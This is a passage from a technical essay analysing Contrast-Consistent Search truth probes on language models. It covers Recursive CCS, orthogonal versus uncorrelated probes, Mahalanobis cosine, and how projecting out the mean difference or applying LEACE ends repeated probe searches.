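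A penalty on large weights limits this kind of overfitting. Roger trained his probes with a mild penalty, and removing it made the test loss much worse and lowered the accuracy somewhat. He recommended more data or a stronger penalty for anyone who wants probes that are consistent as well as accurate.

Burns didn't think the difference between training and test questions mattered much for a method without labels, because people who want answers to hard questions can include those questions in the training data. He thought of CCS as a way of sorting statements into two groups, and cared more about whether it sorted them correctly than about the loss. Another commenter objected that most papers on unsupervised learning use a test set.

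Burns's answer is reasonable if someone can check the accuracy. Otherwise they must rely mainly on the loss, and a low loss on the training questions is weak evidence when there are more dimensions than examples.

### Bugs in the code and the lack of a rerun

Roger's experiment depended on early software. The researchers behind CCS had released their code in two forms, a public repository and a zip file, and Roger warned that both contained major bugs. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* gives the details. In the repository, the probe lacked its sigmoid function. Roger worked from a modified version of the zip file, which had other problems:

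- For GPT-J, the code added a space and an end-of-text marker after each answer. Roger's own tests showed how sensitive GPT-J is to what comes last.
- The code subtracted the averages before splitting the data into training and test questions, so the test questions had a small influence on the training data.
- The code scaled the activations differently from the method in the paper.

Roger published his own version of the code and described the changes as relatively small. The bugs matter most for comparisons with the accuracies in the original paper. They are less likely to explain why accuracy persists across rounds, since every round used the same activations.

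UnifiedQA and GPT-J are also old models, released before ChatGPT. The clearest result comes from UnifiedQA, whose training on question answering may have made the difference between right and wrong answers unusually prominent. Burns suggested repeating the experiments on models without that training, such as the original T5.

No one appears to have published a rerun of Recursive CCS on a newer model. Later studies have mostly run CCS only once, and even the first round can be weak on harder material. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS reached 67% on school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 53% on the Alpaca benchmark. These figures use the best layer and whichever sign of the probe scored higher. The paper's own unsupervised method scored 77%, 91% and 68%. A repeated search on Alpaca would start near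 chance, so its accuracy could not fall much in later rounds.

The closest thing to a rerun is Schouten and Bloem's test on Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model. They scored each of the top five principal components of the differences between halves as a truth probe. These components are orthogonal to one another, and Burns and colleagues had used only the first. Usually one component was accurate and the others were close to chance. For statements about which country a city is in, the first component scored 99% and the next four scored between 41% and 63%. The accurate component wasn't always the first. When the researchers read the activations at the full stop instead of the answer, the second component was the accurate one for the city statements, at 97%, and the fourth was for a set of comparisons, at 94%.

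This is compatible with Roger's 20 accurate directions because principal components have to be uncorrelated as well as orthogonal, meaning that no straight-line rule can predict a pair's score on one component from its score on another. Two probes that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the questions, so their scores will normally be strongly correlated. Principal component analysis therefore tends to gather the variation related to truth into one component. Recursive CCS requires only that the directions be orthogonal, so it can return many probes with nearly the same scores.

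Schouten and Bloem also developed a method that returns a full list of orthogonal directions, ranked by how strongly the two halves of a pair vary in opposite ways along each. On COPA, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something good or bad. For "The host served dinner to his guests", it scored "His guests went hungry" above "His guests were gracious". The second direction identified the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 30 ordinary CCS runs.

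## How can orthogonal probes give the same answers?

Orthogonal probes can give the same answers because a model can represent the same fact in many components of its activations at once. Roger described his twenty orthogonal probes as "using completely different information". This is right in one sense, because no probe can use the component that an earlier probe used, but a later probe can use another component that represents the same fact. Whether two probes give similar answers depends on how the activations vary together as well as on the angle between the probes' weights.

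### Two toy examples

In the comments on his post, Roger gave a simple case in which every true statement has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe that reads only the first activation classifies every statement correctly, and so does a probe that reads only the second. The directions of these probes are the coordinate axes, which are orthogonal to one another. With 4,096 activations, there would be 4,096 orthogonal probes that all give the same, correct answers. A search that removed one axis at a time would keep scoring 100% until no activations were left.

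Alex Mennen, a commenter on the post, had suggested a noisier version, in which each activation equals a shared quantity X plus its own small random error. Suppose X is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each activation alone then gives the right answer for 97.7% of statements, and any two agree on about 96%. Roger called this "high correlation redundancy" and agreed that real datasets have it too.

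Burns made a similar guess about the twenty probes. He wrote that if true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, a large range of boundaries should separate them.

Geometry limits how far apart orthogonal probes can place the average true and false statements. Let δ be the mean difference, the vector from the average false statement to the average true one. A probe with unit direction w separates the two averages by a gap of w·δ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared gaps along orthogonal directions can't add up to more than the squared length of δ. If twenty probes have equal gaps, each gap is at most 1/√20, or about 22%, of the length of δ. The probes can all be accurate only if the statements in each group vary little along all twenty directions. For 92% accuracy with bell-shaped scores, the standard deviation within each group must be below about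 8% of the length of δ along each direction.

### Orthogonal weights and uncorrelated scores

The condition for two probes to be orthogonal, a·b = 0, involves only their weights a and b. Their scores on a statement x are a·x and b·x, and the covariance of the two scores is

Cov(a·x, b·x) = aᵀΣb

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of activations i and j. Multiplying out the two weighted sums gives the formula, since each pair of activations contributes its covariance times the two weights. The scores are uncorrelated only if aᵀΣb = 0.

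The two conditions are the same if all activations vary equally and independently, because Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. They are also the same if either direction is a principal component of the data. Otherwise, orthogonal probes generally have correlated scores. In the worked example with eight statements, the search found the orthogonal directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0). Their scores match on six of the eight statements and have opposite signs on the other two, so their correlation is 0.5.

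Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores gives a number between −1 and 1:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

This covariance-weighted cosine, usually called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data. Without Σ, it would be the ordinary cosine of the angle between the two directions.

The next table uses three activations. The first two come from Mennen's example, with the same noise as above, and the third is always zero.

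| Weights of a | Weights of b | Ordinary cosine | Covariance-weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 5) | (1, −1, 5) | 0.93 | 0 |

In the top row, both probes track X. In the second row, the orthogonal probes are unrelated, but probe b has only 50% accuracy because it subtracts one copy of X from the other, leaving only noise. In the bottom row, two unrelated probes look almost parallel because they share a large weight on a constant activation.

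The probes in the third row are orthogonal, yet they give identical scores to every statement because they differ only in their weight on the third activation, which is always zero. Projecting out the first probe's direction also doesn't remove the information that probe used. The projection turns an activation vector (x₁, x₂, 0) into (x₁/2, x₂, −x₁/2), which still contains half of the first activation and now has the negative of that half in the third position.

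This could account for some of the directions that Recursive CCS found. If a component hardly varies, training is likely to leave its random starting weight nearly unchanged. Roger considered a cosine of 0.4 between CCS runs with different seeds quite large for spaces of this size. It is large compared with random directions, but two probes with that cosine can still differ in most of their weights. Roger didn't report how much the activations varied along each of his twenty directions, so the size of this effect in his experiment is unknown.

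### How well the weighted cosine predicts accuracy

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested both cosines on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained a probe on one set of true and false statements, tested it on another, and compared its direction with that of a probe trained on the second set. The datasets covered several kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and fiction, and several kinds of lying.

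AUROC measures a probe's performance as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, whether or not the probe transferred. A probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, reached only 0.60 on definitions. The ordinary cosine was similar for both pairs. Ying and colleagues explain this by the distribution of the model's activations, which have 8,192 dimensions but vary almost entirely within fewer than 100 effective dimensions by the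 paper's main estimate, or fewer than 200 by the estimate in its appendix. A probe's weights in the thousands of other dimensions hardly affect its scores but count fully in the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test in other layers, in two smaller models, and on gender classification and standard language benchmarks. R² stayed above 0.93 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.06 for the ordinary cosine, on benchmarks that included several of the datasets used to test CCS.

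They also proved why the relationship is so close. For any probe, let d be half the gap between its average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within each group. If the two groups are equally large and the reference probe separates them very well, the weighted cosine approaches

d / √(1 + d²)

which is the correlation between the probe's scores and the true labels. A near-perfect reference probe is almost a copy of the labels, so a probe that correlates with it must be accurate. The high R² is therefore mostly a fact about linear classifiers. It fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was a mean difference, which separates the groups less well. The poor result for the ordinary cosine tells us more about language models, because it depends on how unevenly their activations vary.

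Predicting accuracy this way requires labels for the reference probe, but researchers can compare two candidate probes without labels because Σ can be estimated from unlabeled activations. In a repeated search, they could therefore check whether each new probe merely reproduces an earlier probe's scores.

### How low can the correlation between accurate probes be?

The proof splits the covariance matrix into two parts, which also shows what it would take for two accurate probes to be uncorrelated. With equal numbers of true and false statements,

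aᵀΣb = aᵀΣ_within b + ¼(a·δ)(b·δ)

where Σ_within describes the variation among true statements and among false statements, averaged over the two groups. The Σ_within term measures whether the probes deviate from their group averages in the same direction on the same statements. The term with δ is positive whenever both probes score true statements higher on average. Two accurate probes can have uncorrelated scores only if the Σ_within term is negative enough to cancel it.

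If two probes have the same d, and ρ is the correlation between their scores within each group, their overall correlation is (ρ + d²)/(1 + d²). When scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, accuracy depends only on d, and is 84% for d = 1 and 92% for d = 1.405. Since ρ can't be less than −1, two probes that are both more than 84% accurate must have positively correlated scores, whatever the angle between their weights. Two 92% accurate probes whose scores are uncorrelated within each group (ρ = 0) still have an overall correlation of 0.66, because both probes' scores differ between true and false statements.

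### Small cosines in other studies

Almost any two directions in a language model's activation space are close to orthogonal because the space has so many dimensions. The cosine of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average angle of 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions. A small cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things.

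Researchers still sometimes treat a low cosine as strong evidence that probes detect different things. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes for six aspects of metacognition in five models. The ordinary cosines between the probes averaged less than 0.06 in every model, which the paper takes as confirmation that the six aspects are structurally independent. But it also found that 68–97% of the variance among the mean activation differences lay along a single component, a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. The six probes may well detect different things, but the correlations between their scores would be better evidence of this than the cosines.

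The probes with small cosines in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) were all trained to detect which side a model takes when its instructions conflict. The researchers fitted probes to Llama-3.1-8B by three methods, including a mean difference and logistic regression. The average cosines between the resulting directions were 0.022, 0.069 and 0.296. All three methods separated the two outcomes cleanly, although the plots show each method at a different layer. A flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction, so the three directions must belong to three different boundaries between the same two groups, not to a single boundary as the paper describes.

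### Why random probes do well

We can work out what the 75% average accuracy of Roger's untrained probes implies about the activations. CCS answers a question by comparing the two halves of a contrast pair, so we represent each question by the vector difference between them. These vectors form two groups, one for questions whose right answer is "Yes" and one for "No". Let D be the distance between the averages of the two groups. Let S be the total within-group standard deviation, the square root of the summed variances of all the activations within a group.

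Roger drew the weights from a bell curve and scaled them to length one. In n dimensions, half the gap between the groups along such a direction is (D/2) × z/√n, where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The spread within each group is close to S/√n for almost every random direction, provided that the noise is spread over many dimensions. With 50 equally noisy dimensions, for example, it varies by only about 10% from one direction to another. Dividing the half-gap by the spread cancels √n and gives

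d = r × z, where r = D/(2S)

Choosing the better of the two signs makes d positive, so d = r|z|. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probe's accuracy is the chance that another independent draw y from a standard bell curve is less than r|z|.

To average over all random probes, plot |z| on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis. The points fall on the right-hand half of the plane and are equally dense at every angle. Those with y below r|z| lie under a line that rises from the origin at an angle of arctan(r). They take up the lower quarter of the plane plus that angle, out of half a turn in total, so

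average accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(r)/π

If r = 1, the average is exactly 75%. The distance between the groups is then twice the total standard deviation within each.

The gap between the groups accounts for r²/(1 + r²) of all variance in the pair differences, where r is the same ratio. The table shows this share for several averages, including some that Fry and colleagues measured in the smaller UnifiedQA.

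| Average accuracy of untrained probes | r | Share of variance due to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (RTE) | 0.13 | 2% |
| 60% (BoolQ) | 0.32 | 10% |
| 75% (Roger's easier datasets) | 1.00 | 50% |
| 79% (IMDB) | 1.28 | 62% |

On the film reviews, then, the right answer would account for most of the variation between the halves. These shares are rough, since real activations don't meet the assumptions exactly. Low accuracies are especially unreliable because choosing the better sign gives a random guesser an average of 52% on a test set of 400 questions, the size Burns and colleagues used for most datasets.

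Contrast pairs make such a large share possible because subtracting one half from the other cancels most of what the two have in common, such as the topic of the question. When Ying and colleagues plotted single statements, the true and false ones overlapped along the directions of greatest variance and separated along directions with less variance. Random probes should be much less accurate on single statements.

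Random directions also did badly in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which tried to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations in six models. The average AUROC was about 0.5 in every layer. Because a random direction and its reverse are equally likely, that average would be about 0.5 for any data unless the researchers chose the better sign for each direction, which the paper doesn't mention. The results stayed in a narrow band around 0.5 across ten random seeds, which is better evidence that individual directions were near chance.

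### Do the twenty probes make different mistakes?

Orthogonal probes can agree because they track the truth while making mistakes on different questions. We can test this for Roger's twenty probes by working out how accurate they would be combined.

Suppose that all twenty are 92% accurate, that their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that their deviations from the group averages are independent. Adding the scores multiplies the gap between the groups by 20, but the standard deviation grows only by √20. The combined probe therefore has

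d = √20 × 1.405 = 6.28

About two in 10 billion values from a bell curve fall beyond that distance, so the combined probe would make about two mistakes in 10 billion questions.

No linear probe on these models comes close to that. A combination of linear probes is itself a linear probe, because adding their weighted sums is the same as adding their weights. A probe trained with labels could learn that combination, yet the labeled probes of Burns and colleagues averaged 89.8% on UnifiedQA across all ten datasets. Roger's 90% rule probably raised the average on his datasets, but the best labeled probes that Fry and colleagues trained on the smaller UnifiedQA reached only 95%.

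The probes must therefore make mostly the same mistakes. If every pair of probes has the same within-group correlation ρ, the combined probe has d = 1.405 × √(20/(1 + 19ρ)). The table shows how quickly the benefit of combining the probes shrinks as ρ increases.

| Within-group correlation between probes | Accuracy of twenty 92% probes combined |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99999998% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% |
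| 0.5 | 97.4% |
| 0.75 | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 92% |

For the combination to reach only 95%, the correlation would have to be about 0.72.

The figure of 2 in 10 billion depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, and real data rarely match a bell curve in the extreme tails. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that the scores of most probes on their models were roughly bell-shaped, but that is weak evidence about events this rare. A majority vote doesn't need the assumption. If twenty probes were each right 92% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong about once in 2 million questions, counting ties as half wrong. A vote isn't a linear probe, though, so the accuracy of a labeled probe isn't a strict upper limit on the vote's accuracy.

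The assumption of equal accuracy matters less. Roger's later probes were somewhat less accurate than the first, and accuracy differed between datasets. But even if twenty independent probes were each only 75% accurate, combining them would give 99.9% accuracy.

Limited training data is a more serious concern, because a labeled probe with 1,024 weights trained on a few hundred questions may not learn the best combination. But a good combination here would need only the sign of each probe and equal weights. If a combination that easy to learn were nearly perfect, labeled probes would probably score above 90–95%.

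Shared mistakes could come from several sources, and the test doesn't show which. If a review has the wrong label in the dataset, every probe that classifies it correctly counts as wrong. If the model processes a question incorrectly, all the probes read activations that contain the same error.

### Would combining the probes help?

A commenter on Roger's post asked whether an ensemble of the twenty probes would do substantially better than the best single probe, and expected that it would because orthogonal probes should use roughly uncorrelated information. Roger doubted it. He argued that a linear combination of probes trained with labels shouldn't beat a single such probe, because training would already have found that combination. He didn't expect much from combining CCS probes either, and certainly not more than a probe trained with labels could achieve. Another reply said that the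 ensemble would often do better on test questions, because averaging cancels uncorrelated errors.

Roger's argument limits how accurate a linear ensemble can be, but an average of several CCS probes could still be more accurate than any one of them. CCS trains without labels, so it can't search for the most accurate combination. Averaging can also cancel quirks that each probe's weights picked up from its training questions. It can't correct mistakes that all the probes share, and the independence test suggests that most mistakes are shared. Roger mentioned in a footnote that linear combinations of his probes also had low loss and high accuracy once he adjusted their scale and threshold, but he ran those experiments on older code and gave no figures.

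Three years later, Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, tried a different kind of ensemble. They combined 128 or 256 probes on Llama 3.1 models, using either random directions or principal components. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the statements. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on an easy labeled task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

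The benefits were inconsistent. Ensembles of principal components avoided CCS's mistake of sorting political claims by leaning instead of accuracy. They did not succeed with online comments, where most methods detected toxicity even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same study, that ensembles improved performance "occasionally (but not reliably)".

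The commenter had hoped that orthogonal probes would be roughly uncorrelated, as principal components are. But uncorrelated probes can't all be highly accurate, so most of the probes in such an ensemble must carry little information about truth. The researchers also tried rescaling the probes to give their scores equal variance, so that a few high-variance directions wouldn't dominate the ensemble. This made the results worse on math problems where the prompt included a professor's opinion about the answer.

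## Why can removing one well-chosen direction end the search?

Recursive CCS kept finding accurate probes for twenty rounds, but Roger could also end the search in one step by projecting out the mean difference between true and false statements, which he computed using the correct labels. After that, new probes were right only about 50% of the time, whether they were trained with CCS or with labels. Projecting out the first CCS probe's direction had lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%.

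The comparison is a little unfair to CCS, because computing the mean difference requires labels. But labels alone don't explain the result, because Roger notes that logistic regression, which also learns from labels, seems to leave about as much information behind as CCS does.

### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

Projecting out the mean difference, δ, gives true and false statements the same average activations. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that no linear probe can then have a lower loss than a constant guess if the loss is convex.

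Logistic regression and SVMs both use convex losses. With a convex loss, the average loss over several scores is never less than the loss at their average score (Jensen's inequality). In logistic regression, for example, a true statement with score s has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−s)). Scores of 3 and −1 have losses of 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68, while their average score of 1 has a loss of 0.31.

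Suppose a linear probe has weights w and constant b, and let μ be the average activation vector that both groups now share. The true statements and the false statements then have the same average score, w·μ + b. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each statement's score with its group's average can't raise the average loss. This replacement gives every statement the same score, so for any linear probe, some constant guess does at least as well.

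Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse for the loss used in logistic regression: if no linear probe beats a constant guess, the averages must be equal. With equal numbers of true and false statements, moving the weights from the best constant guess along a direction w initially changes the loss at a rate of −¼(w·δ), so the loss falls whenever w·δ is positive. The research group EleutherAI later extended the converse to other common losses. With a suitable scale and threshold, a direction w can beat a constant guess exactly when w·δ is positive. A search with labels can therefore keep finding such directions until δ is a weighted sum of the directions it has removed.

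The theorem doesn't cover CCS, whose loss isn't convex and doesn't use labels. But a similar argument suggests why CCS fails too. For any direction w, the average difference between the scores of the true and false halves of a pair is w·δ, which is zero after the projection. If these differences are spread symmetrically around zero, the true half has the higher score in only half of the pairs.

### An accurate threshold can survive

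The theorem is about loss, and a probe with a poor loss can still have high accuracy. Suppose a model has one activation with these values:

| Statements | Nine in ten | One in ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| False | −1 | 9 | 0 |

The averages are equal, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the statements correctly. Logistic regression won't find this threshold because training drives the weight to zero. With a weight of 1, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 9.00 = 1.18, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess, because the loss on the few outliers is so large.

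These data are linearly guarded under Belrose and colleagues' definition, which is based on loss, but not under the one Haghighatkhah and colleagues used, which is based on accuracy. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about AUROC, which is 0.81 for the threshold example. They also point out that the averages are exactly equal only in the sample used to compute them, so new statements may show a small gap.

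The eight statements in the earlier worked example have the same weakness. If we remove their mean difference, the averages become equal, but a threshold still classifies six of the eight correctly.

Roger acknowledged the problem in the comments and suggested that something like the median would work better than the mean. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already proposed such a method, using the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that any flat boundary through it leaves as many of the group's points as possible on each side. Removing the direction between the two groups' Tukey medians guarantees that any linear classifier will then make at least a certain number of errors, but finding the medians takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

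Removing even the best single direction can leave the two classes almost linearly separable. The same researchers constructed datasets in d dimensions where, whichever direction is removed, some linear classifier misclassifies at most about one in d of the smaller class. If the smaller class were 1,024 false statements in 1,024 dimensions, that would be about one mistake.

The labeled probes in Roger's experiment therefore had to fail, at least on the data used to compute the mean difference, even if an accurate threshold remained. The failure of CCS is more informative because its loss on a single pair can't exceed 2, so a few outliers can't dominate training as they do in logistic regression. Since CCS also fell to about 50% accuracy, these datasets probably don't contain an easily found threshold like the one in the table.

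### How much each removal takes

Let θ be the angle between a probe's direction and δ. The probe's gap between the two averages is the length of δ times cos θ, and projecting out the probe's direction closes that gap. This takes away cos²θ of the squared distance between the averages. After k orthogonal removals, the squared distance that remains is

|δ|² × (1 − cos²θ₁ − cos²θ₂ − … − cos²θₖ)

where every angle is measured from the original δ. A squared distance can't be negative, so the shares can't add up to more than 1. In the worked example, δ is (10, 5, 0). The first direction took 80% of the squared distance and the second took the remaining 20%, which is why the third round found nothing.

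| Angle from δ | Share of squared distance removed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 75% | 50% |
| 45° | 50% | 71% |
| 60° | 25% | 87% |
| 77° | 5% | 97% |
| 88° (typical random direction in 1,024 dimensions) | 0.1% | 99.95% |

Over twenty rounds, the average share can be at most 5%, which corresponds to an angle of 77 degrees. At most one of the twenty directions can be less than 45 degrees from the mean difference δ. So in a long run of accurate probes, nearly all of them must be far from δ.

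Such probes can still be accurate if the activations in each group vary little along their directions.

### Why trained probes miss the mean difference

One commenter asked why training doesn't find the mean difference if that direction contains all the information. Roger answered that training rewards a classifier only for sorting the data correctly, not for making later classifiers fail.

The two goals can favor very different directions. Suppose one activation averages 4 higher on true statements than on false ones, and another averages 2 higher. Within each group, the two activations follow independent normal distributions with standard deviations of 4 and 1. The best classifier divides each component of δ by that activation's variance, so its weights are in the ratio 4/16 to 2/1, or 1 to 8. It relies mostly on the second activation, which has a smaller gap but much less noise.

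| Direction | Accuracy as a probe | Share of squared distance removed | Best accuracy after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier | 87% | 31% | 68% |
| Mean difference | 73% | 100% | 50% |

The mean difference is a worse probe here, but removing it leaves nothing for another probe to use.

SVMs can also miss δ because, as Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain, only the points at the edges of the groups determine an SVM's direction when the groups can be separated. Moving hundreds of points inside either group would change that group's average but might not change the SVM's direction.

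Trained weights are also noisier than averages. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions computed from separate halves of the same data. For English text in one model, the cosine between the two halves' directions was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for logistic probe weights. In another model, the figures were 0.88 and 0.68. Much of each probe must therefore depend on which examples it was trained on.

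Probes sometimes stay close to δ. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine between logistic regression and the mean difference of 0.98 or 0.99 for compassion, depending on the model. At a cosine of 0.99, removing the probe's direction once removes 98% of the squared distance between the group means. For honesty in Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more, the cosine was 0.80, so one removal would remove 64%.

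Directions trained to change a model's behavior can be nearly orthogonal to the mean difference. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared optimized vectors with mean differences and found absolute cosines of at most 0.04, although adding either kind of vector to the activations had similar effects. Removing a direction with that cosine would remove less than 0.2% of the squared distance between the two means. These vectors were built for steering, so they are only indirect evidence about probes.

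### Do random starting weights prolong the search?

Training may also leave part of a CCS probe's random starting weights in place. Roger used AdamW, a common training algorithm, with a weight decay of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, this decay shrinks a weight that gets no other updates by only 1% over 1,000 steps.

The agreement between runs limits how close the probes could have been to δ. If ten probes trained from different seeds all have cosines of 0.4 with one another, a level Roger called quite large, their average squared cosine with any fixed direction is at most (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10 = 0.46. Removing one such probe's direction would therefore eliminate, on average, at most 46% of the squared distance between true and false statements.

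But random starts can't be the main reason for long searches in general. A standard SVM has one best direction wherever training starts, yet INLP with SVMs needed many rounds to remove gender.

Schouten and Bloem confined the CCS probe to directions in which the training activations varied and fixed the length of its weights. Average accuracy changed by at most one point on the five datasets where CCS worked well, so leftover weights in the excluded directions made little difference to accuracy. Those weights could still have prolonged a repeated search, because removing a direction made up largely of unused weights removes little information. Schouten and Bloem didn't repeat the search, so this part of the explanation remains untested.

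### One projection instead of many

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested the mean difference on the gender experiment with word vectors. INLP generally needed 10 to 15 rounds to bring a linear classifier close to chance, while their method needed one projection. When neutral words were included, equalizing the three group averages took two directions.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) makes a similar comparison on BERT for three grammatical properties. The table gives the number of rounds or directions, then the accuracy of a linear classifier after removal.

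| Property | Always guessing the most common class | INLP | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, two classes | 50% | 14 rounds: 50.5% | 1 direction: 50.6% |
| Gender, three classes | 33% | 12 rounds: 34.9% | 2 directions: 34.2% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 classes | 11.4% | 779 directions: 9.7% | 41 directions: 14.3% |
| Detailed part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2% | 765 directions: 10.8% | 45 directions: 16.7% |
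| Broad part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8% | 240 directions: 33.9% | 12 directions: 24.1% |

Mean projection left accuracy only a few points above guessing for grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, with about a twentieth of the directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues warn that outliers can pull the averages away from most of the data, so they recommend control tests.

LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, also equalizes the averages but changes the activations as little as possible. For two groups, it replaces an activation vector x with

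x − [a·(x − μ) / (a·δ)] δ, where a = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average of the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which must be invertible for the formula to work. The direction a is the best one for predicting the label by linear regression. LEACE uses a to measure how much to subtract, then subtracts that amount along δ.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four points. The true statements are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the false ones are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The average true statement is 2 units directly above the average false one, so ordinary projection sets every height to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE moves each true statement down by 1 and each false one up by 1, for an average squared change of 1. The true and false statements then occupy the same two positions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

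### Choosing a direction without labels

A search without labels can also find a direction close to δ. It can use the differences obtained by subtracting the "No" half of each contrast pair from the "Yes" half. When "Yes" is right for half of the questions, these differences form two groups, centered on δ and −δ. This separation adds |δ|² to the variance along δ. If |δ|² is large compared with the other variation, the first principal component of the differences lies close to δ.

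Removing one well-chosen direction seems to end the search in Schouten and Bloem's tests on Llama-2-7b. On five datasets, the first component of the differences at the answer token was between 87% and 100% accurate, and the second was between 45% and 63% accurate. CCS was just as accurate as the first component on these datasets, so we can't predict from the first probe's accuracy how many more a search will find.

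Removing one component doesn't always end the search. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the first and third components both reached 77% accuracy. Two probes with bell-shaped scores can be uncorrelated at that accuracy, since they must be positively correlated only when both exceed 84%.

Schouten and Bloem use contrastive eigenproblems to choose directions by a different rule. For a direction v, their rule multiplies the scores of the two halves of each pair, (v·x⁺)(v·x⁻), and adds up the products. The sum is strongly negative when the halves tend to fall far apart on opposite sides of zero. The first direction has the most negative sum, the second has the most negative sum of any direction orthogonal to the first, and so on. The method solves for all of them at once and needs no random starting weights.

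The eigenvalues give the sizes of these sums, which indicate how many features differ between the halves. One direction stood out for Amazon reviews and two for COPA. COPA's top direction tracked sentiment and identified the right answer only 53% of the time, compared with 70% for the second. Removing the top direction on COPA would therefore make the next probe more accurate, and a search that stopped after one round would miss truth.

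The same method can separate features that are easy to confuse. Schouten and Bloem applied it to statements about cities, half of them negated. The first direction separated true sentences from false ones. The second tracked whether the claim would be true without the negation, and the third tracked whether the sentence was negated. The first two features always agree on affirmative sentences.

### Are the activations redundant?

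Roger concluded from his ablation that "intrinsic redundancy" in the data didn't explain why Recursive CCS found many directions, since one direction contained all the linearly available information. Alex Mennen disagreed. In his example of noisy copies, removing the average of the copies removes the information even though the data are highly redundant.

Roger replied that the activations did have this "high correlation redundancy". He had meant to deny "high ablation redundancy", in which no single removal would eliminate the information.

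Mennen argued that ablation redundancy measures nonlinearity. If a feature is a weighted sum of the activations, v·x, and Σ is their covariance matrix, projecting out the direction Σv leaves every remaining linear score uncorrelated with the feature. A single removal can fail only if the feature is nonlinear. His example was x² + y², where x and y are independent. After x is removed, y carries as much information about the total as x did, but not the same information. Roger agreed that a linear feature can always be removed this way, but still thought "redundant" should describe something that can be removed without loss.

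The equal-means theorem supports Mennen on the main point. Removing the mean difference stops logistic regression from finding another direction whether the data contain one copy of a feature or 4,096, so the result can't rule out redundancy. Another commenter reproduced the effect with simulated points in three dimensions and suggested that it might be a fact about linear algebra rather than language models. Roger agreed that it wasn't specific to neural networks, but pointed out that a classifier can still beat chance if there are outliers.

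Burns read the ablation as a sign that the model has, in effect, just one truth-like feature. The theorem undermines this reading too. Suppose a model represents two features that agree on every labeled statement, as the top two features for cities do on affirmative sentences. The mean difference includes both, so removing it ends the search, even though the two features could imply opposite answers to other questions.

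Burns also suggested approximating the mean difference without labels, by using a CCS probe to sort statements into two groups and taking the difference between the groups' averages. If the probe mislabeled a random 8% of each group, the result would be 0.84δ, which has the same direction as δ. Real mistakes depend on the probe's scores, so the direction would be somewhat off. But removing it would probably close much more of the gap than removing the probe's own direction, so the search would end sooner on the same activations.

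## What have repeated searches found in newer models?

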